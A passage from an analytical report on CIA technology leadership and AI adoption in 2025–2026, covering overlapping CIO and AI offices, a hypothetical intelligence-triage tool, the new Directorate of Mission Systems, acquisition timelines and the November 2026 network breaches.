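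Both men thought the problem went beyond technology. Soong said the greatest barriers were culture and a shortage of people who understood both AI and the mission. Less than two years earlier, Mulchandani had said there was little cultural resistance inside the agency. Both statements can be true, since an analyst may be happy to let a chatbot summarise news but much less willing to let a machine decide which secret reports to read first.

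### An illustration: the morning triage tool

Both panellists looked forward to a system that would sort the night's intelligence before an analyst arrived. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said AI "coworkers" would help with basic tasks inside analysts' platforms in the coming years, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The following case is invented to illustrate what one such tool would need, and the CIA's real procedure may differ.

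An analyst covers one country's missile programme. About 500 items arrive overnight, and she can read perhaps 40 before her first meeting. A developer in her unit builds a tool that ranks them. It works well for a month on a small sample of reports, and her colleagues ask for it.

The developer first needs a model and goes to the Office of Artificial Intelligence, whose platform already offers several. That office would want to know how often the tool puts an important report near the bottom of the list. Soong told the January panel that the CIA was moving towards an AI governance board and an AI risk roadmap, so a board might have to review the results. If the model comes from a company, the contract has to satisfy NSPM-11, which requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable an AI system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

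The sample reports were on one network, but the full night's reports come from several, and the CIO's staff would have to build and maintain the connections between them. The Chief Data Officer's staff would settle common labels for dates, places and access. Lawyers may have to approve some of the links, given Mulchandani's remark about legal barriers. The tool also needs a security authorisation. Raman has said in GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA's Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says* that AI can speed up this process, with people still making the final judgement.

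The CTO would ask whether to build the tool at all, since a company may already sell a better one or may soon do so. Taxson advised suppliers to show that a product runs on classified systems with no internet connection, since one that works on ordinary networks may fail there. With no CTO publicly in place, it is unclear who would compare building a tool with buying one.

If two other units have built similar tools in the meantime, somebody has to choose one for the shared platform and persuade the others to give up theirs. The January panel's report describes this tension but does not identify who chooses.

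If the tool ranks an urgent report 312th and the analyst misses it, the fault could lie in several places. The CIO's staff would be responsible for a late data feed, the data office for a missing label, and the AI office for a model that ranked the report badly. The unit may also have told its analysts to rely too heavily on the ranking. Unless one named person is responsible for checking the tool from end to end, each office can show that it did its own part properly and the report can still go unread.

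### Whether separate posts help

Raman has argued for a separate AI chief. Without one, she said, AI adoption could become fragmented and less compliant with the rules, and offices could duplicate one another's work. Another argument is that a CIO who has to keep a worldwide network running will always have something more urgent to do than test a new model, while an AI office can spend all its time on models, training and evaluation. The quick arrival of new models that Soong described fits this argument, although it also depended on cloud services that the CIA had bought through contracts older than his office.

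Recruiting outside talent is a weaker reason for a separate post. The CTO post brought in an entrepreneur who had spent most of his career outside government, and he might well have refused a job that was mostly running networks. But the CIA had already found people with industry experience for the CIO's office. Edwards had worked at start-ups and Gallina at IBM, and Gallina said DDI had a higher share of mid-career recruits than any other directorate.

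The main objection concerns duplication, which Raman's post was supposed to prevent. Soong still listed "eliminating redundancies" among the agency's next steps, and Taxson warned about redundancies five years after the AI office opened. These statements do not prove that the office failed, since operational units built their own systems long before it existed, and more people will build AI tools as the tools become easier to build. But they do suggest that appointing an AI leader does little to reduce duplicate tools if that leader cannot stop people from building them.

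Mulchandani's search for new technology overlapped with other efforts. DDI had a small team called Digital Futures for companies that had never worked with the CIA, the Directorate of Science and Technology had started CIA Labs, and the agency worked with In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm that invests for the intelligence community. More routes into the CIA can help a small company that would otherwise find none, but the company may also end up making the same pitch to several offices. Ratcliffe admitted in 2026 that the agency had not always coordinated its approaches to companies well.

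Unclear responsibility is the more serious risk. In 2017 the task force on the WikiLeaks theft found that no single officer had the power to keep all of the CIA's systems secure. The agency has since added a CTO and a CAIO, but as the CIA has described them, neither post has that power. A triage tool makes the lack of such an officer more dangerous because it gathers reports that the agency used to keep in separate places. Specialist posts could still work well under one superior with authority over all of them, and in 2024 Gallina came close to being that person for the CIO and the CAIO. But neither she nor the CIA publicly made clear what authority she had over the systems that operational units ran themselves.

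## The change from Digital Innovation to Mission Systems, 2025 to 2026

In October 2025 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, took the Center for Cyber Intelligence, which runs the agency's hacking and cyber-espionage, out of DDI and made it a mission center. It had been part of DDI since 2015. The CIA did not announce the move at the time, possibly because of a long government shutdown, according to The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency’s cyber espionage division*. A spokeswoman later confirmed the move, saying Ratcliffe wanted to strengthen cyber operations "in support of the president's priorities".

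The promotion gave the center priority access to money and staff, and its leaders now report directly to Ratcliffe. A former CIA official described the center to The Record as a "huge outfit with a huge budget". The agency also moved the work of the technology mission center, which Burns had created, into other offices.

The center's move out of DDI matters to the CIO because in 2016 an employee stole the center's hacking tools from a mission system that the center ran itself. Before the move, the head of DDI supervised both the center and the CIO and could settle disputes between them. That job now falls to the agency's top leaders, who have far less time for disputes about audit logs and passwords. The practical loss may be small, though, since having the same superior did not prevent the theft.

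On 9 February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced a new framework for buying technology, with central vetting of suppliers and a "streamlined IT authorization process". Efstathia Fragogiannis, who had joined as procurement chief in November 2025 after working at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead the framework. According to Washington Technology's *CIA announces new acquisition framework to speed tech adoption* (2026), a CIA official said that slow government buying hindered new companies and that competition with China made the change more urgent.

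Ratcliffe presented the whole programme at an Amazon conference in Washington on 30 June 2026 and announced that DDI had become the Directorate of Mission Systems (DMS). His prepared speech describes the change only as recent, while The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency’s tech approach* dates it to 2025.

### What stayed in the directorate

DDI had a very broad scope, and its former second-in-command increased its annual budget to more than $3 billion, according to The Cipher Brief's *Sean Roche*. No comparable figure for DMS is public.

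DMS has no offensive cyber or open-source duties. Ratcliffe said it would concentrate on "core functions like cybersecurity and advanced data and infrastructure services". The offensive work moved out with the Center for Cyber Intelligence. Ratcliffe did not say where the open-source staff had gone.

He did not mention the CIO or the ITE either. The CIO's work is largely infrastructure, so the office very probably moved into DMS, but no public statement confirms it. No public statement appears to name the head of DMS either. On its leadership page, the CIA credits Ratcliffe with establishing the directorate but names only the director, deputy director and executive director. The last publicly named head of DDI was Gallina, appointed in 2024.

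If the CIO did move into DMS, the change could help the office by reducing a problem Gallina had worried about, a directorate with too many urgent duties. Hacking operations no longer draw the attention of the directorate's head away from networks, data and cybersecurity, so the head may give more consideration to a request to replace old equipment.

The change could also make the CIO less important. DMS's remaining functions are close to those of the CIO, the Chief Data Officer and the Chief Information Security Officer combined. The head of DMS therefore has a job much like a CIO's, but with wider powers, and might take over some of the CIO's decisions. Federal law requires the CIO to advise the agency's head on buying IT, but the CIA has not said how the CIO shares that work with Fragogiannis, the procurement chief.

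The directorate's new name leaves unclear who controls mission IT. Ratcliffe did not explain whether the Directorate of Mission Systems would have authority over the systems that operational units run for themselves or only provide services to those units.

### The data sprint

Ratcliffe also announced an "aggressive data sprint", meant to make the agency's mission data easier to find and use. A sprint, in software work, is a short period in which a team concentrates on one set of tasks. This one has three parts:

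- **Common standards:** units would normalise their data, as Jones had urged. Otherwise, if one unit files a person's surname first and another files it last, a search may treat one man as two.
- **Joined-up holdings:** the agency would connect collections that it keeps apart, so that one search can cover several of them.
- **Training:** officers would learn to use the new tools. They also create much of the data, and a standard is of little use if the person filing a report leaves half the fields blank.

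If the agency joins two databases before agreeing on standards, an analyst gets access to both but still has to work out by hand which records belong together.

Ratcliffe described most of this in the future tense, saying, "We will drive data standardization across the Agency." This suggests that in mid-2026 the CIA still lacked common standards in at least some areas, about eight years after Edwards called for consistent data and two years after ODNI complained in its roadmap of data held in separate systems. Ratcliffe gave no end date, number of databases or measure of success. He also did not name an official in charge, although the CIA has had a Chief Data Officer since 2015.

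The sprint does have one advantage over those earlier efforts, because the director can order every part of the CIA to use a standard. Edwards could only ask operational units to adopt one, and ODNI could only recommend one to the agencies. The sprint's success may depend on whether the director is willing to overrule a unit that says its mission needs a different format.

### Amazon's offer and the systems still to move

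At the same conference, Amazon announced up to $1 billion in credits for intelligence agencies that move qualifying workloads to its cloud. A workload is an application together with its data and the computing it needs. The credits run until October 2030 and are open to all 18 agencies under Amazon's existing C2E contract, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026).

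Amazon explained the offer by saying that "many workloads have yet to migrate" and that the cost of moving had kept some "locked in on-premises systems", which run on machines at the agencies' own sites. This was 13 years after the CIA first chose Amazon to build a cloud for the community. Amazon profits from every move and has a reason to stress how much is left, but it would have little use for the offer if the agencies had already moved nearly everything. The statement covers the whole community and does not show how much of the CIA's own work is still outside the cloud.

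Spread evenly over the life of the programme, the credits come to about $230 million a year for all the agencies together, or about 3 percent of the $8 billion a year that the community was spending on IT when it bought C2S. The credits could pay for moving some difficult systems but not for rebuilding most of them, and old applications often need rebuilding before they run well in a cloud. A system that moves may also need a new security authorisation. Amazon reported that Ratcliffe had confirmed the CIA would use the programme, although the prepared text of his speech does not mention it.

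### How long it takes to buy technology

Ratcliffe's most specific claims were about how long the CIA took to adopt new technology. He said that before he took office in January 2025, the agency needed up to 24 months on average to buy a technology for agency-wide use, and a security assessment then took at least nine more. Those figures add up to about 33 months, and Ratcliffe said the whole process often took three years or more. Amazon gave the old acquisition time as 12 to 24 months, so 24 may be closer to the worst case than to the average. Ratcliffe's goal was to complete most acquisitions within six months.

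It is not clear whether the six months include the security assessment. The difference is large:

| | Purchase | Security assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025, on Ratcliffe's figures | Up to 24 months | At least 9 months | About 33 months |
| Goal, if it covers only the purchase and the assessment takes as long as before | 6 months | At least 9 months | At least 15 months |
| Goal, if it covers both steps | Included | Included | 6 months |

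The CIA's February announcement supports the shorter total, because it said the framework was meant to cut the time from defining a requirement to receiving "operating authority", which comes only after the security assessment. The Record also understood Ratcliffe to mean that nearly three years had become roughly six months. But the announcement gives no number of months, and Ratcliffe's wording suggests that the six-month goal covers only the purchase. He used "acquire" for the 24-month step, treated the security assessment as something that followed it, and then set the goal for "acquisitions". The streamlined authorisation process should shorten the security assessment too, but the CIA has given no new figure for it.

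Ratcliffe cited one result, "nearly 400 acquisitions in just 6 months", which he said would once have taken several years. That is about 15 a week, but the rate does not show how long each purchase took, since every one could have begun two years earlier. Ratcliffe also did not say how many were large systems and how many were small orders, such as a few extra software licences.

FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* described the purchases as the framework's early result, but the framework was less than five months old on the day of the speech. A six-month count must therefore include some purchases from before the launch. It was also too early to know whether most purchases would meet the goal, because any purchase that began under the framework and was still unfinished on 30 June had been under way for less than six months. In his prepared text, Ratcliffe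 said only that the agency was "moving towards" the goal.

These figures seem to clash with Edwards's claim in 2017 that a CIA developer could get new software in minutes. The two men were timing different steps. A new product normally goes through something like this:

1. A unit defines what it needs.
2. The agency checks the supplier and signs a contract.
3. Security staff assess the product, and an official authorises it.
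4. A developer installs it and tries it on real data.

Edwards's figure of minutes covered only step 4, for about 100 products that a marketplace had already vetted. Ratcliffe's 24 months covered the acquisition in step 2 and perhaps some of step 1, and his nine months covered step 3. Edwards had also mentioned nine months, but he meant the old wait before anyone could try a product, so the match is a coincidence.

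Both accounts can be true, and together they suggest that the marketplace sped up the last step for a limited range of software, while a large purchase outside it still took years. In 2017 a developer could test a listed database within hours, but an agency-wide system from a company new to the CIA still had to go through the whole process.

### "Smart risks" and security

Ratcliffe defended the faster pace by arguing that delay also carries risk. He said that technology arriving after three years was already outdated, and that adversaries were working to steal and use American advances in the meantime. "We can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging technology," he said. The CIA would instead take "smart risks, experiment, and course correct". *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reported that President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in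 national security also ordered intelligence agencies to speed up their purchases.

He has a good case against the old assessments. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that critics call the federal authorisation process slow, duplicative and ineffective. The brief is about the military, but the criticism matters here because a long assessment is not necessarily thorough. The network from which the CIA's hacking tools were leaked had formal approval. Central vetting could also reduce waste, since several units would no longer need to investigate the same supplier. But a mistake in the single check would affect every unit that relies on it.

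Ratcliffe's argument is weak where it relies on course correction, which works only if someone notices the mistake and can undo it. An officer can replace a translation tool that makes errors, but the CIA could not take back the files stolen in 2016 and did not notice the theft for about a year. A sensible policy would therefore allow more risk with tools that handle little sensitive data and keep slower checks for any system that connects many secret collections, which is what the data sprint is meant to do. Ratcliffe did not publicly distinguish between these two kinds of system.

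He also said the agency was delegating purchasing decisions "to the lowest possible level", so that the people closest to a problem would make them. This should produce tools that officers want, but units had similar freedom with their own systems before the 2016 theft. Delegated buying can avoid repeating that mistake if an independent official still decides whether a product may run on the network. The February announcement does not identify that official. Justin Doubleday, a reporter who discussed the framework on Federal News Network's *The Federal Drive with Terry Gerton*, called speed against security "always the big challenge" for intelligence agencies and said it "remains to be seen" whether the CIA can balance them.

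In November 2026, a classified network at the National Security Agency was down for days, and other government and company systems also failed. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said the outages came largely from a rush to patch and upgrade systems before hackers with AI tools could attack them, according to Cooper (2026), in *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says*. The outages showed that hurried change can do harm, but Clayton's explanation also supports Ratcliffe's point that waiting is dangerous, because slower patching would have left the systems open to those hackers for longer.

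The CIA had a breach of its own that month. A CIA official confirmed "a disruption to an unclassified network" and said the agency had resolved it with no effect on classified systems, according to Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026). The other details come from anonymous sources, who said the intruders had reached a system for analysing open-source intelligence and exposed some unclassified information, and that the breach also affected ODNI and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Investigators did not know who was responsible, although two people said early signs pointed to China, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a reprint of the original New York Times report. A security adviser told Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA,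 ODNI*, that such a system can be sensitive even if it holds no secrets, because analysts' searches show what the agency is interested in. None of these reports mentions the CIO or identifies which office ran the system, and open-source work had already left the CIO's old directorate.
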